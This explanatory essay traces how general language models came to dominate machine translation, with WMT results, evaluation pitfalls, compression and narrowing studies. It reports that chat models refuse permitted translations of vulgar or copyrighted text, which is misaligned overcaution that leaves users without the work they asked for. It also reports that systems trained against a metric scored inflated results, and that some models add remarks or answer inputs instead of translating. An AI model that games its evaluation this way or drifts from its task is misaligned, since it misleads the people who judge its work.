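The paper defines a text's difficulty for a given system and target language as the score human judges give the translation. If a system's translations of two texts score 60 and 90, the first text was harder for it. An estimator has to predict these scores from the source text alone. The best one, Sentinel-src-24, is a language model trained on source texts and the scores of their past translations, from which it learns which features of a text tend to be associated with low scores.

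To test an estimator, the researchers checked how well its ranking of texts matched the ranking by human scores. They used Kendall's tau, which is based on comparing the texts two at a time. Ignoring ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. The researchers calculated this for each system and language and averaged the results:

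| Method | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 |
| Length of the text | 0.121 |
| GPT-4o's rating of the difficulty, given the target language | 0.080 |
| Rarity of the words | −0.040 |

Without ties, a score of 0.182 would mean putting 59% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. The score is low partly because a text can be hard for one system or language and easy for another. Even an ideal estimator that gave each text a single score for all systems and languages would reach only 0.224. The difficulty of the texts also correlated more strongly between machines (0.151 to 0.221) than between machines and a human translator (0.109 to 0.137).

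Some of the texts that an estimator of this type ranked as hardest seem to require knowledge. In "City get a nice easy draw at home", a football fan will recognise "City" as a club and take "draw" to mean the selection of an opponent, not a tied match. Another example is a headline about a baseball player leaving the Astros for the Blue Jays. But the researchers attributed the difficulty of the first text to its complex construction and the difficulty of the second to the incomplete grammar of headlines. The score doesn't indicate which explanation is right. Sentinel-src-24 also has a strong tendency to rank long texts as harder, and these offer more opportunities for errors of every kind.

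An estimator might well class "The box was in the pen" as easy because it is short and grammatically simple. It could also learn to rate such sentences as easy if the people who scored its training examples overlooked fluent translations with the wrong kind of pen. A better test of whether it detects the need for knowledge would be to compare its scores for "The box was in the pen" and "The ink was in the pen", which differ in only one word.

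Difficulty estimates are more useful for finding texts that people should examine. Kocmi and colleagues used a later version, Sentinel-src-25, to choose the hardest news articles, speech clips and social media threads for the 2025 competition. They did not have enough literary texts to select in the same way, which may partly explain why those were the easiest. Choosing hard texts makes the competition better at exposing weaknesses, but the error rates on them don't measure how often a system fails on ordinary texts.

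## How did general language models take over translation?

The systems in the 2018 dispute over human parity were trained almost entirely on translations. By 2025, most entries in the annual competition used language models first trained to predict text of all kinds. Between those years, researchers first reused translation networks for other language tasks, and later found that networks built to predict text could translate.

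### What a network learns from parallel text

In September 2016, Google began to replace the statistical system behind Google Translate with a neural network, starting with Chinese to English. The network's encoder turned the source sentence into a series of vectors, and its decoder used attention to draw on them as it wrote the translation. Google's team reported that the network made about 60% fewer errors than the statistical system when human judges compared their translations of isolated, simple sentences.

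For each pair of a source text x and a human translation y, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

L = −log p(y | x)

This loss falls only when the human translation becomes more probable, so the network learns a fact about the world only if the fact helps it predict translations. Suppose "pen" means an enclosure in one sentence pair out of a million. The English–French collection in Google's experiments had 36 million pairs, so it would contain 36 examples. The network would learn nothing from English text about playpens unless that text was paired with a French version.

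Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google then trained one network on several language pairs at once. They kept the design and put a marker in front of the source text to indicate the target language. The network could translate even between language pairs that were not in its training data. One version was trained only on translations between English and Spanish and between English and Portuguese. Its BLEU score from Portuguese to Spanish was 24.75, compared with 30.91 for translating through English with two separate networks and 31.50 for a network trained directly on Portuguese and Spanish.

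To see how this worked, Johnson's team plotted the network's internal vectors for 74 sentences, each in English, Japanese and Korean. The three versions of a sentence lay close together, which suggests that the network represented part of the meaning the same way regardless of language. But the sharing was incomplete. In another model, many of the vectors for Portuguese-to-Spanish translation lay in a separate region, and translations tended to be worse the further their vectors were from the usual ones.

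In 2017, Bryan McCann and colleagues at the software company Salesforce tested whether such knowledge was useful outside translation. They trained a network to translate English into German, then reused only its encoder in programs that classified film reviews, answered questions about a passage, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. The programs improved, and did so more when the encoder had learned from more translations, so learning to translate had evidently taught the network something general about English.

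Training networks to predict text soon gave better results than training them to translate. In 2018, Matthew Peters and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a network only to predict the next and previous words of English text. They then used its vectors to identify the meanings of ambiguous words, and scored 69.0 out of 100. With McCann's translation encoder, the score was 64.7, slightly below the 65.9 for always choosing a word's most common meaning. The networks also differed in design and in the amount of training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. But prediction has the advantage that it can use more text, because it doesn't need human translations.

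### Translation as a by-product

In 2019, OpenAI trained a language model called GPT-2 on text from web pages. Its developers had tried to filter out languages other than English, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text. They gave the model a few English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, then a new English sentence and another equals sign. GPT-2 continued with an attempt at French. Its translations from English were poor, slightly worse than those of a program that replaces each word using a dictionary, but nobody had trained it to translate.

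GPT-3 followed in 2020. It was more than a hundred times larger, and about 7% of the words in its training text were not in English. The table shows BLEU scores on the same English–French test.

| System | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 25.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-3, 64 examples in the prompt | 32.6 | 39.2 |
| Best result with parallel text that OpenAI found | 45.6 | 35.0 |

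GPT-3 translated much better into English, the language it had seen most, than out of it. From French to English it scored 39.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while the best dedicated system OpenAI's researchers had found scored 35.0. They doubted that 35.0 was the best result anyone had achieved, so the comparison showed that a general model could come close to dedicated systems when translating into English, but not that it had overtaken them.

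The ability has a simple source. Suppose a web page contains a sentence x and then its translation y. The loss of a language model on this text is

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

The last term is the loss used to train a dedicated translation system. Training a language model on the page therefore also trains it to translate, although its developers never set translation as a task.

In 2023, Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster at Google measured how many translations appeared in the training text of PaLM, one of the company's large language models. They searched the text for passages in more than one language, then compared the sentences in them to find translated pairs. About 1.4% of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair. Google had trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, so the search still found more than 30 million pairs in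 at least 44 languages, almost as many as the whole English–French collection from 2016. Languages with more text of their own in the training data also had more translations.

Some of these passages showed how people label translations on the web. When the researchers used the same style in prompts that contained no example translations, PaLM translated better from English.

They also trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with and without the bilingual text. Both translated substantially worse without it, but the larger model's loss was smaller. Accidental translations were therefore an important part of the explanation, but a large enough model might need few of them. The team did not retrain the full PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how well it would have translated without the bilingual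 text.

This explains how a general model can have an advantage in working out what a word means, as BLOOMZ did with the horse's "blaze". The model learns how the languages correspond from translations and picks up facts from the far larger amount of ordinary text.

### The competitions of 2023 to 2025

In the 2023 competition, only two systems used large language models, and both did well in most language pairs. In special tests, GPT-4 was excellent on informal text by internet users but weaker on legal texts and on the gender of speakers. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, the report on the 2024 competition, the organisers (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) announced that the era of large language models had arrived, though translation remained an unsolved problem. They reported that Anthropic's general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners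 in 9 of 11 language pairs, and that the human translation was in the top group in 7.

The 2025 competition was larger. Kocmi and colleagues evaluated 60 systems, including 24 they had collected themselves from language models and online translation services. They used recent texts so that few models would have been trained on them, and only texts originally written in the source language, because translated text differs in style from original writing. Professional annotators marked errors in whole documents and gave scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general model, won in 14 language pairs. The human translation was in the top group for 6 of 15 language pairs, down from 7 of 11.

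In *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, a set of slides for the translation industry, Dranch (2025), one of the organisers, reported that the older kind of service (Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex) scored below large language models on every task.

Human translations fell in the rankings partly because some of them were poor. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined competitions in which annotators had marked errors in the human reference translations as they did in the machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, a reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, no reference came first in any of the three pairs, and the references ranked 2nd, 6th, 8th and 9th. Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. In one 2023 competition from Chinese to English, the reference ranked 12th of 16, so a bad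 reference could lose even before the strongest language models arrived.

These ranks look worse than the 7 of 11 top places in the same year, though the two results are not directly comparable. A top group contains every translation that is not significantly worse than the best, so a human translation in second place can belong to it. The three competitions that Kim's team examined also marked errors differently. Both results concern the translations that the organisers bought, which are not necessarily the best a human translator could produce.

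### The specialist that fell

One 2025 entry shows why human judges remain necessary. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation specialist from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in the automatic ranking in all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower than the best systems. It still reached the top group among the smaller, openly released models in 10 language pairs.

The organisers had warned of such an outcome. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, released in August 2025, cautioned that automatic scores may favour systems that write several translations and use a metric to choose one. The reason is statistical. Write a candidate's metric score as

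m = q + e

where q is its real quality and e is the metric's error. Choosing the candidate with the highest m selects for good translations, but also for errors in the translation's favour. If q and e are independent, follow normal distributions and vary equally, only half of the gain in the score is real. A system that gains 4 points by choosing among candidates has improved by 2, and the other 2 would disappear if a person judged the result.

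Training on a metric has the same effect. Tencent rewarded its Hunyuan-MT models with scores from XCOMET, a neural metric, according to its report on the models. The organisers used a metric from the same family in the automatic ranking. This is a likely reason for the fall, though other differences between how people and metrics judge translations may have contributed.

For 2026, the organisers decided to publish no preliminary automatic ranking and to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones. WMT (2026) also encouraged its human translators to start from a machine translation and correct it, and planned to have no human reference translations for many language pairs.

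### Where things stood in 2026

Participants in the 2026 competition wrote their papers before the results of the human evaluation were out, so they relied on automatic judges. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used a small OpenAI model to mark errors in the translations for 21 language pairs, then ranked the systems in each pair. The corrected machine translations had the best average rank, 1.3. Two elaborate entries from Alibaba, Wayfinder and Lumen, averaged 4.5, just ahead of the general model GPT-5.5 at 4.6. Human translations written from scratch averaged 13.3.

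Those two human averages cover mostly different languages. Both kinds of human translation were available only from Czech into German and Vietnamese, where the corrected version came first and the version from scratch came 15th. Kim and colleagues suggest that corrected translations may be more polished, or that the judge may give lower scores to the freer choices people make when translating from scratch. They leave this for human judges to settle.

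The ranking also suggests that the judge is unreliable in small languages. GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model from OpenAI, ranked 18th on average but came first in Ladin, a language of northern Italy. Cohere's entry came first in Northern Sámi, which is not one of the 50 languages its developers set out to cover.

Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares a newer specialist model with general models and commercial services on 20 of the competition's language pairs. The researchers used two scores out of 100, TransRubric and GEMBA, both of which use language models to compare a translation with a reference. TransRubric uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model as judges, while GEMBA uses GPT-OSS-120B.

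| System | Type | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning | General language model | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, with reasoning | General language model | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, without reasoning | General language model | 86.9 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | Translation specialist | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | Commercial translation service | 66.5 | 67.0 |
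| iFlytek Translator | Commercial translation service | 60.3 | 59.2 |

The gap between the language models and the two services is too wide to depend on the choice of judge. The order at the top is less certain, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is one of the two judges for the score on which it leads, and its lead over GPT-6.1-Sol is smaller under GEMBA.

Other results have the same weakness. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave Lumen 4.60 points out of 5, between GPT-5.5 at 4.63 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 4.59. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had also supplied the reward during Lumen's training. *In the Blind* (2026) reported that Google's specialist TranslateGemma had the best MetricX score in 11 of 16 language pairs, but Google had trained TranslateGemma partly on scores from a version of MetricX. Given the fall of Shy-hunyuan-MT, such results are good evidence that specialists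 are among the best systems, but not that they are the best.

Even people struggle to tell which of two strong translations is better. For *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored three translations of each of 217 texts. On average, they agreed with a panel of experts on which of two translations was better in only 54.7% of cases, compared with 59.9% for TransRubric. The experts had started from the annotators' scores, which should have favoured the annotators. Users can therefore learn very little from a difference of a point or two between leading systems.

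### Translation services on general models

In 2024 Google used PaLM 2, a successor to PaLM, to add 110 languages to Google Translate. In December 2025 it began using Gemini to translate text in the service, first in the United States and India and between English and nearly 20 other languages. Google's announcement emphasised idioms and slang, and gave "stealing my thunder" as an example of a phrase that Translate would no longer render word for word. Users still entered a text and received a translation, but a general model now produced it instead of a network built only to translate.

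Other companies trained general models further and sold or released them as translators. Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen-MT, a translation service that covers 92 languages, on its general model Qwen3 (Qwen, 2025). Tencent released Hunyuan-MT the same year, and its latest version covers 102 languages, up from 38 in the previous one. Google followed in January 2026 with TranslateGemma, built from its open Gemma 3 models.

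The role of parallel text has changed as well. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe how the company Cohere made a translator from a general model, using human translations only in the first stage of training. After that stage, the model could translate more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, which left few mistakes to learn from. For the later stages, the team looked for documents that the model mistranslated. One language model marked the errors in a translation and another corrected them, for up to ten rounds. The team then trained the translator to prefer the corrected version to its own.

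People who tested early versions found that, despite its broad knowledge, the model had trouble with tone, politeness and idioms. To address each problem, the team added examples to this training, including 512,000 translations of sentences from English collections of idioms.

### When ignoring an instruction is an error

In 2026 the competition added instructions on how to translate each text. Systems could ignore them, but WMT announced that "not following instructions will be considered a translation error". It listed four kinds of instruction, and the examples of errors here are invented.

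| Instruction | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Use a formal or informal voice | A German reply to a customer uses the familiar *du* where the instruction asks for formality |
| Follow a glossary | A printer manual has another word for "driver" than the *Treiber* in the glossary |
| Preserve a file format | The words are right, but the translated web page no longer displays |
| Reproduce an expressive style | "yuhuuuuuu" becomes a plain "yes" |

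In the notation used so far, the system's task changes from p(y | x) to p(y | x, i), where i is the instruction. The same translation of a text can now receive different scores under different instructions. If the source is full of slang, an equally slangy translation is right by default but wrong if the instruction asks for formal language. Human translators are used to such requests from clients, but the competition had previously judged translations largely without taking them into account.

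A participant asked whether instructions might substantially change a text's format or presentation. Kocmi (2026) replied on the competition's mailing list that they would not, that the event still tested only translation, and that systems that take no instructions could "easily compete". The annotators would also see the instructions and would mark a failure to follow them like any other error.

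An instruction can only determine how the system translates. Requests for a summary or an answer to the author's question belong to the separate competition for multilingual instructions. Still, the input now includes a request in ordinary language, which a network trained only on pairs of sentences can't interpret. This makes translation a little more like the work of a general assistant.

Some instructions don't need a general model. Wang and colleagues use ordinary code to extract the text from a web page or data file, have Lumen translate it, and put the pieces back. A dedicated system could do the translation in the same program. A glossary is harder to apply, because a word in the text may not have the meaning that the glossary assumes. A manual for a delivery company's software might mention both a printer driver and the driver of a van, but only the printer driver is a *Treiber* in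 German. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere trained their model with glossaries that included irrelevant entries, so that it would not copy every term into the translation.

Translating well and following instructions are also partly separate skills. After training on translation quality, Lumen still made mistakes with style, terms and formats because the reward did not cover them. Its developers corrected this by having it learn from a larger general model. In their tests, the final version followed instructions adequately in 83.4% of cases, the same share as GPT-5.5. The rate ranged from 60.6% for English-to-Russian translation to 100% for English-to-Japanese.

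General models also introduce new kinds of error. Unlike a dedicated translation network, a chat model may refuse to translate a text it classifies as harmful. It may also add a remark of its own. The 2026 programme from Machine Translate includes "I'm Sorry, I Can't Translate That", a challenge set for such failures.

### Where dedicated systems still compete

Commercial translation services are most competitive when the test involves only translation. Kocmi and colleagues compared Cohere's North Small Translate with two of these services. The first column gives XCOMET scores for translations of an extended version of the 2024 competition texts. The second gives a language model's scores for translations of the 2026 texts. All scores are out of 100. The lead author also organises the competition.

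| System | 2024 texts | 2026 texts | Following a glossary | Preserving web and data formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 80.6 | 83.6 | 89.7 | 93.7 |
| DeepL NextGen | 81.8 | 81.4 | 47.8 | 64.5 |
| Google Translate | 80.8 | 68.2 | 38.1 | 48.8 |

On the 2024 texts, both services scored slightly higher than Cohere's model. DeepL also scored higher on a test of long texts, 56.5 to 48.9. Both services scored far lower on glossaries and formats, which suggests that instructions account for some of Google's low score on the 2026 texts.

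*Hy-MT3* reports a similar pattern for Microsoft Translator, which trailed Tencent's largest specialist by 19 points on the 2026 competition texts but by fewer than 6 on a standard set of sentences translated between English and other languages. The competition texts are also longer and more varied than the standard sentences, so instructions may explain only part of the difference.

Some of these commercial services now use language models alongside or in place of the original dedicated systems. DeepL describes its newer models as language models specialised for translation, and Google offers developers both a neural translation model and one based on a language model. A score for "Google Translate" may therefore come from either model.

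The older methods also survive in languages with little text on the web, which leaves general models little to learn from. *Hy-MT3* reports a TransRubric score of 76.8 for iFlytek, a Chinese commercial service, in translation between Mandarin and five other languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. Among general models, Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored about the same (76.9) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored lower (70.7), both without written reasoning, but GPT-6.1-Sol scored 92.1 with reasoning.

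For the Northern Sámi system in the 2026 competition that uses hand-written rules, the developer could write down the grammar and build on existing dictionaries instead of waiting for millions of translated sentences. Other researchers combine the approaches. The same programme lists a study of Ainu, an endangered language of Japan, in which a general language model translates with help from a dedicated network and dictionaries.

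Dedicated networks also have the advantage of being small. Firefox translates web pages on the user's own computer, so the text never leaves the machine, and its networks take up only a few tens of megabytes for each language pair. Tencent's smallest specialist model scored 70.6 on the 2026 texts, ahead of Microsoft Translator, but its 1.8 billion parameters take up more than a gigabyte at ordinary precision. Few people would want to download that much just to read a foreign newspaper.

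## Can a general model be reduced to a translator and nothing more?

A translation service built on a general language model has abilities its users never asked for. The model may also be able to write programs, solve equations and give advice. Reducing it to a translator can mean three things. Developers can make the model smaller, so that it costs less to run or fits on a phone. They can remove its other abilities, so that no prompt could get it to solve an equation. Or they can leave those abilities in the model and try to keep it from using them.

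Shrinking a model, removing its other abilities and keeping it to the role of translator are separate goals, and achieving one does not achieve the others. A compressed model may keep every ability of the original in a quarter of the space, and a model that can only translate may still need a data centre. Size is easy to measure, but showing that an ability is gone requires testing the model on other tasks. To check whether a model keeps to its role, researchers count how often it returns something other than a translation.

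### What further training removes

Further training on translations can weaken a model's other abilities. *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) compared translation specialists with general models on two tests of general ability. IFEval gives a model 541 instructions and uses a program to check whether it followed them. In M-ArenaHard, a language model compares the tested model's answers to open-ended requests with Qwen2.5-72B's answers, and a score of 50% means the two are about equally good. The last column gives XCOMET scores for translation into seven widely used languages.

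| Model | Type | M-ArenaHard | IFEval | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-R, 13B | Translation specialist | 0.2% | 0.0% | 81.0 |
| GemmaX, 9B | Translation specialist | 0.02% | 0.2% | 84.3 |
| Tower-v2, 70B | Translation specialist | 4.0% | 51.2% | 86.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | General language model | 13.4% | 66.9% | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | General language model | 50.0% | 88.4% | 84.7 |
| Tower+, 72B | Translation specialist | 54.5% | 89.0% | 86.7 |

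ALMA-R and GemmaX seem to come close to being only translators, but their narrowness also made them worse at translation. When a request included rules, for example about dates or currencies, the two models produced a translation only after Rei and colleagues deleted the rules. The models also often stopped after the first or second paragraph of a longer text.

Tower+ shows that a model specialized for translation can keep its general abilities. Only about 22% of its 1.3 million fine-tuning examples involved translation, and the rest included mathematics, programming and question answering. It translates about as well as Tower-v2 but does far better on M-ArenaHard, a test of general abilities, although some of the improvement comes from a different base model. TranslateGemma, Google's translation model, also kept its ability to work with more than text, according to *Scaling Model and Data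 for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026).

Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, tested what a model forgets without such precautions. They trained Meta's general model Llama 3.1 8B on a million examples of translation between Spanish and English. Translation quality barely rose, from 86.0 to 87.0 on COMET, while the model's average on eight general tests, covering skills such as mathematics and programming, fell from 66.8 to 55.8. Its score for adjusting a translation's formality, grammatical gender or length on request fell much further, from 71.1 to 32.3.

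For example, when told to translate "what is your favorite movie?" into formal Spanish, the original model used *su* for "your". After the training, it used the familiar *tu*. It got the tone right 56.1% of the time, while a model that always used the same tone would score 50%. The training left most general abilities in place but nearly destroyed one that translation clients need.

The researchers also tried eleven methods of preventing forgetting. The best at protecting general abilities was elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

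total loss = L + λ × Σᵢ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L is the ordinary translation loss, θᵢ is one of the model's parameters, and θᵢ* is its value before training. Fᵢ estimates how much that parameter matters for general tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important parameters close to their old values while letting the others change freely.

This kept the general average at 65.1, but the score for adjusting translations was still only 35.3. Scholz and colleagues suspect that training on translations keeps changing the parameters that control how the model translates, but has much less effect on the ones it uses for mathematics. They did not track individual parameters, so this remains a hypothesis.

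Adding 1,600 examples of requests for a formal tone, along with 800 general ones, kept the score at 67.0. But when the researchers worded the requests differently in training and in the test, the score was only 33.7. The model had partly learned to respond to particular wordings rather than to any request for a formal tone.

Low scores on other tasks do not prove that a model specialized for translation has lost the abilities those tasks require. If it answers every request with a translation, it may have lost the ability to do arithmetic, or it may only have learned to translate whatever it is given. A stronger test would be to retrain it briefly on arithmetic and measure how quickly the ability returns.

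### Compressing a general model

*Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition in which 13 teams tried to make general models smaller and faster without making them translate worse. Most teams started from Google's Gemma 3 12B, which has about 12 billion parameters and takes up 22.7 GiB (about 24 gigabytes).

The most reliable method was quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. The original uses 16 bits per parameter. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values, so each small group of parameters gets its own scale s, and the program stores a parameter w as

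w ≈ s × q

where q is a whole number, for example from −8 to 7. If s is 0.02, a parameter of 0.073 becomes 4 × 0.02, or 0.08. Every parameter may change slightly, but none disappears.

Other teams deleted whole layers of the network, or some of the feed-forward units that make up much of each layer. One team replaced large tables of parameters with products of smaller ones, a method called low-rank factorization. The table shows results for Czech to German.

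| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Size (GiB) | COMET-Kiwi (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7 | 56.3 | 6.3 |
| 4 bits, with image processing and some vocabulary removed | 6.6 | 56.1 | 6.4 |
| 4 bits, four layers removed, then retrained | 6.6 | 55.7 | 7.4 |
| 4 bits, a quarter of the feed-forward units removed | 5.7 | 53.7 | 10.4 |
| 4 bits, half of the feed-forward units removed | 4.3 | 26.5 | 16.8 |
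| The same, then retrained | 4.3 | 44.3 | 14.4 |
| Low-rank factorization, then retrained | 11.8 | 31.5 | 19.8 |

The low-rank version is nearly twice as large as the best 4-bit version but performs far worse, so the compression method matters more than the final size. Retraining recovered only part of the performance lost by removing half of the feed-forward units.

Four teams removed Gemma's ability to process images. A separate part of the network handles images, and a text translator never uses it, so the teams could delete it without affecting the translations. Some also removed vocabulary for scripts that the competition did not need. Microsoft's team kept the Latin, Arabic and Chinese scripts and cut the vocabulary from 262,208 entries to 192,347.

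The model has no such separate part for programming or conversation, and quantization does not target these abilities. A 4-bit Gemma is therefore probably still a general model, although the competition tested only translation.

A team from UCLA tried to remove the parts of GPT-OSS-20B, a general model, that translation uses least. Each layer of the model contains many small networks called experts, and only a few of them process each token. The team measured which experts the model used when translating, removed the less important ones and retrained the rest. As it removed more experts, the English-to-Chinese model shrank from 5.15 to 4.55 GiB, and its COMET-Kiwi score fell from 72.4 to 68.9. The 4-bit versions of the whole Gemma model scored about 76, at 6 to 8 GiB.

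### What the compression scores cannot show

COMET-Kiwi and MetricX are neural networks that estimate translation quality. The organisers used them without human reference translations, so the networks compared each translation only with its source text. Their scores can be badly wrong. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the model with a quarter of its feed-forward units removed scored 70.7 on COMET-Kiwi, against 61.5 for the original, but MetricX rated it slightly worse, with an error of 5.6 against 5.4.

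A loss of world knowledge might not show up even in accurate scores, because mistakes in a few sentences barely change an average. The best 4-bit version in the table scores about 0.2 points below the original on COMET-Kiwi, a difference that Gowda and colleagues treat as noise. The compressed model still translates ordinary text well, but it may have lost many rarely needed facts.

The collapse of other versions does not show that they lost world knowledge either, because a model that can no longer form German sentences will fail to translate "The box was in the pen" no matter what it has learned about boxes.

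Researchers could test this by having a model translate such sentences before and after compression. If the compressed model still wrote good German but chose the wrong kind of pen more often, that would be evidence of lost knowledge.

### How small can a translator be?

Specialisation can partly make up for size. The Decoder's *Google's new open TranslateGemma models bring translation for 55 languages* reports that TranslateGemma with 12 billion parameters has an error of 3.60 on MetricX, compared with 4.86 for the general model of the same size and 4.04 for the general model with 27 billion. These scores probably overstate the improvement, because Google used a version of MetricX in training.

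Small models fall behind most in languages with little text. *Hy-MT3* compares two of Tencent's specialist translation models, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 1.8 billion. In translation between English and a set of widely used languages, the larger model scores 94.8 on TransRubric and the smaller one 88.2. With 64 less common languages, the scores are 92.7 and 77.4. Language coverage matters as well as size. The previous 1.8-billion-parameter version scored 26.9 on the less common languages, before Tencent extended its coverage.

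Firefox's translators are far smaller. *Training efficient neural network models for Firefox Translations* (Mozilla, 2022) describes how they came out of Bergamot, a project in which Mozilla and four European universities developed translation networks that run on an ordinary processor. In *Machine Translation and data at Mozilla* (Pavlov, 2025), a Mozilla engineer reports that the models are typically 20 to 35 megabytes and that their COMET scores differ from Google Translate's by 1% to 5%. The system covered 43 languages at the time.

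Another developer's models, *TranslatePsy EuroNano*, have between 17 and 43 million parameters, stored in about one byte each. Gemma 3 12B has roughly 700 times as many parameters as the smallest of them. Size still affects quality and speed at this scale. Mozilla's *Firefox Translations models* describes its "tiny" versions as the fastest but lower in quality.

Mozilla trains these networks by distillation. A larger translation network, the teacher, translates a large amount of text, and the small network, the student, learns to reproduce the translations. The student is never trained to converse or program, so it is the closest thing in use to a model that only translates.

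The smaller networks translate less reliably. Pavlov writes that training has to prepare them for the typos, emojis, unusual capitals, web addresses, numbers, units and short phrases found on web pages. They probably also lack much of the knowledge needed to translate difficult sentences. The dedicated translators in Emelin and Sennrich's tests did no better than chance on sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, and there is little reason to expect a smaller network trained in much the same way to do better.

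A general model can pass on some of its ability through the translations it writes. Pavlov's team had general models translate millions of sentences and used these translations to train Firefox's networks further. The English–Chinese network improved by 0.5 to 2 COMET points after training on eight million of them, but an English–Russian network trained on one million became slightly worse.

### Can a network learn or keep one skill alone?

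In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tested whether a network can learn a difficult skill from examples of that skill alone. Their artificial task used strings of 64 zeros and ones. In each of four easy versions, the network had to determine whether a different set of four digits contained an odd number of ones. In the hard version, it had to do the same for all 16 of those digits together.

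None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard version learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included the easy versions, 27 of 40 succeeded. The easy versions probably helped because a network can combine their answers. If each of the four answers is 1 for odd and 0 for even, the hard answer is

p = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) mod 2

which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Without the easy versions, the network has to discover the pattern across all 16 digits at once.

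Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. Firefox's networks likewise show that a system can learn ordinary translation without general training. Resolving common-sense ambiguities may be more like the hard version. A model might have to learn the sizes of trophies and suitcases from other text before it could benefit from seeing such a sentence translated. This is only an analogy, because the experiment did not involve language.

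The same paper describes an attempt to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model, to one that predicts Python code. The researchers removed the parts that seemed least important for Python and retrained what was left. After enough retraining, the result was no better than when they had removed parts at random. Their method had evidently not found separate "Python" and "non-Python" parts.

This could also explain why cutting feed-forward units out of Gemma did so much damage. If translation depends on units throughout the network, developers cannot safely delete any large group of them.

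Skills can also survive an attempt to remove them. In networks trained on a version of the digit task, the researchers removed as many units as they could while keeping one skill. A little retraining often brought back part of another skill, though this varied between networks. An extra round of training that pushed whole groups of parameters toward zero removed the other skill in these small networks. The researchers did not test what else the reduced Llama could do, so they have not shown that the method removes unwanted skills from a language model.

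Michaud and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether a general model's abilities are a large collection of separate skills or come from a single general procedure. If the skills are separate, developers should in principle be able to extract one. Otherwise, it may be hard to build a narrow system that is equally good at its task.

Even if a general model's skills are separate, reducing it to a translator poses a further difficulty. A translator doesn't need to be able to write programs, but developers cannot safely remove its knowledge of any subject, because translating a text may require that knowledge.

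### When the model does more than translate

Most developers instruct a general model to translate without removing its other abilities. Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested this approach in *TransClean* by having 12 language models translate 66,000 texts in 22 language pairs and counting outputs that contained explanations or the wrong language. They used three prompts. The first gave only the names of the languages and the text, the second asked for a translation, and the third asked for the translation only.

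| Model | Languages and text only | Asked to translate | Asked for the translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.3% | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | Not tested | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.6% | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| Tower+ 72B | 5.2% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

A few extra words in the instruction made Gemma behave almost like a translation service. Tower+, the specialist, and Qwen3 both rarely added anything under any of the prompts, so a model doesn't need to be specialised to do this. The program that counted the additions used simple rules, such as searching for words like "explanation". Several very different models ended up with rates slightly above 3%, which suggests that many of the remaining cases are false alarms.

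For the first prompt, Qian and Scherrer used another language model to estimate what the unwanted text contained. About a third of it was explanations, 15% was alternative translations, and 12% was off-topic, including replies in which a model introduced itself as an AI assistant.

Pavlov found a similar failure while generating training data for Firefox. A general model was told to translate a short description of the opening of a web page into Russian and to produce only the translation, but it wrote the code for a web page instead. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* reports that users found in early 2026 that Google Translate sometimes answered its input instead of translating it.

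A model can also refuse to translate. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), Vasileva and Sim examined outputs from a WMT competition and found models refusing because of vulgar language, threats or copyright. One model declined to translate a user's profane complaint about a file that would not open, and offered to help with a politer version.

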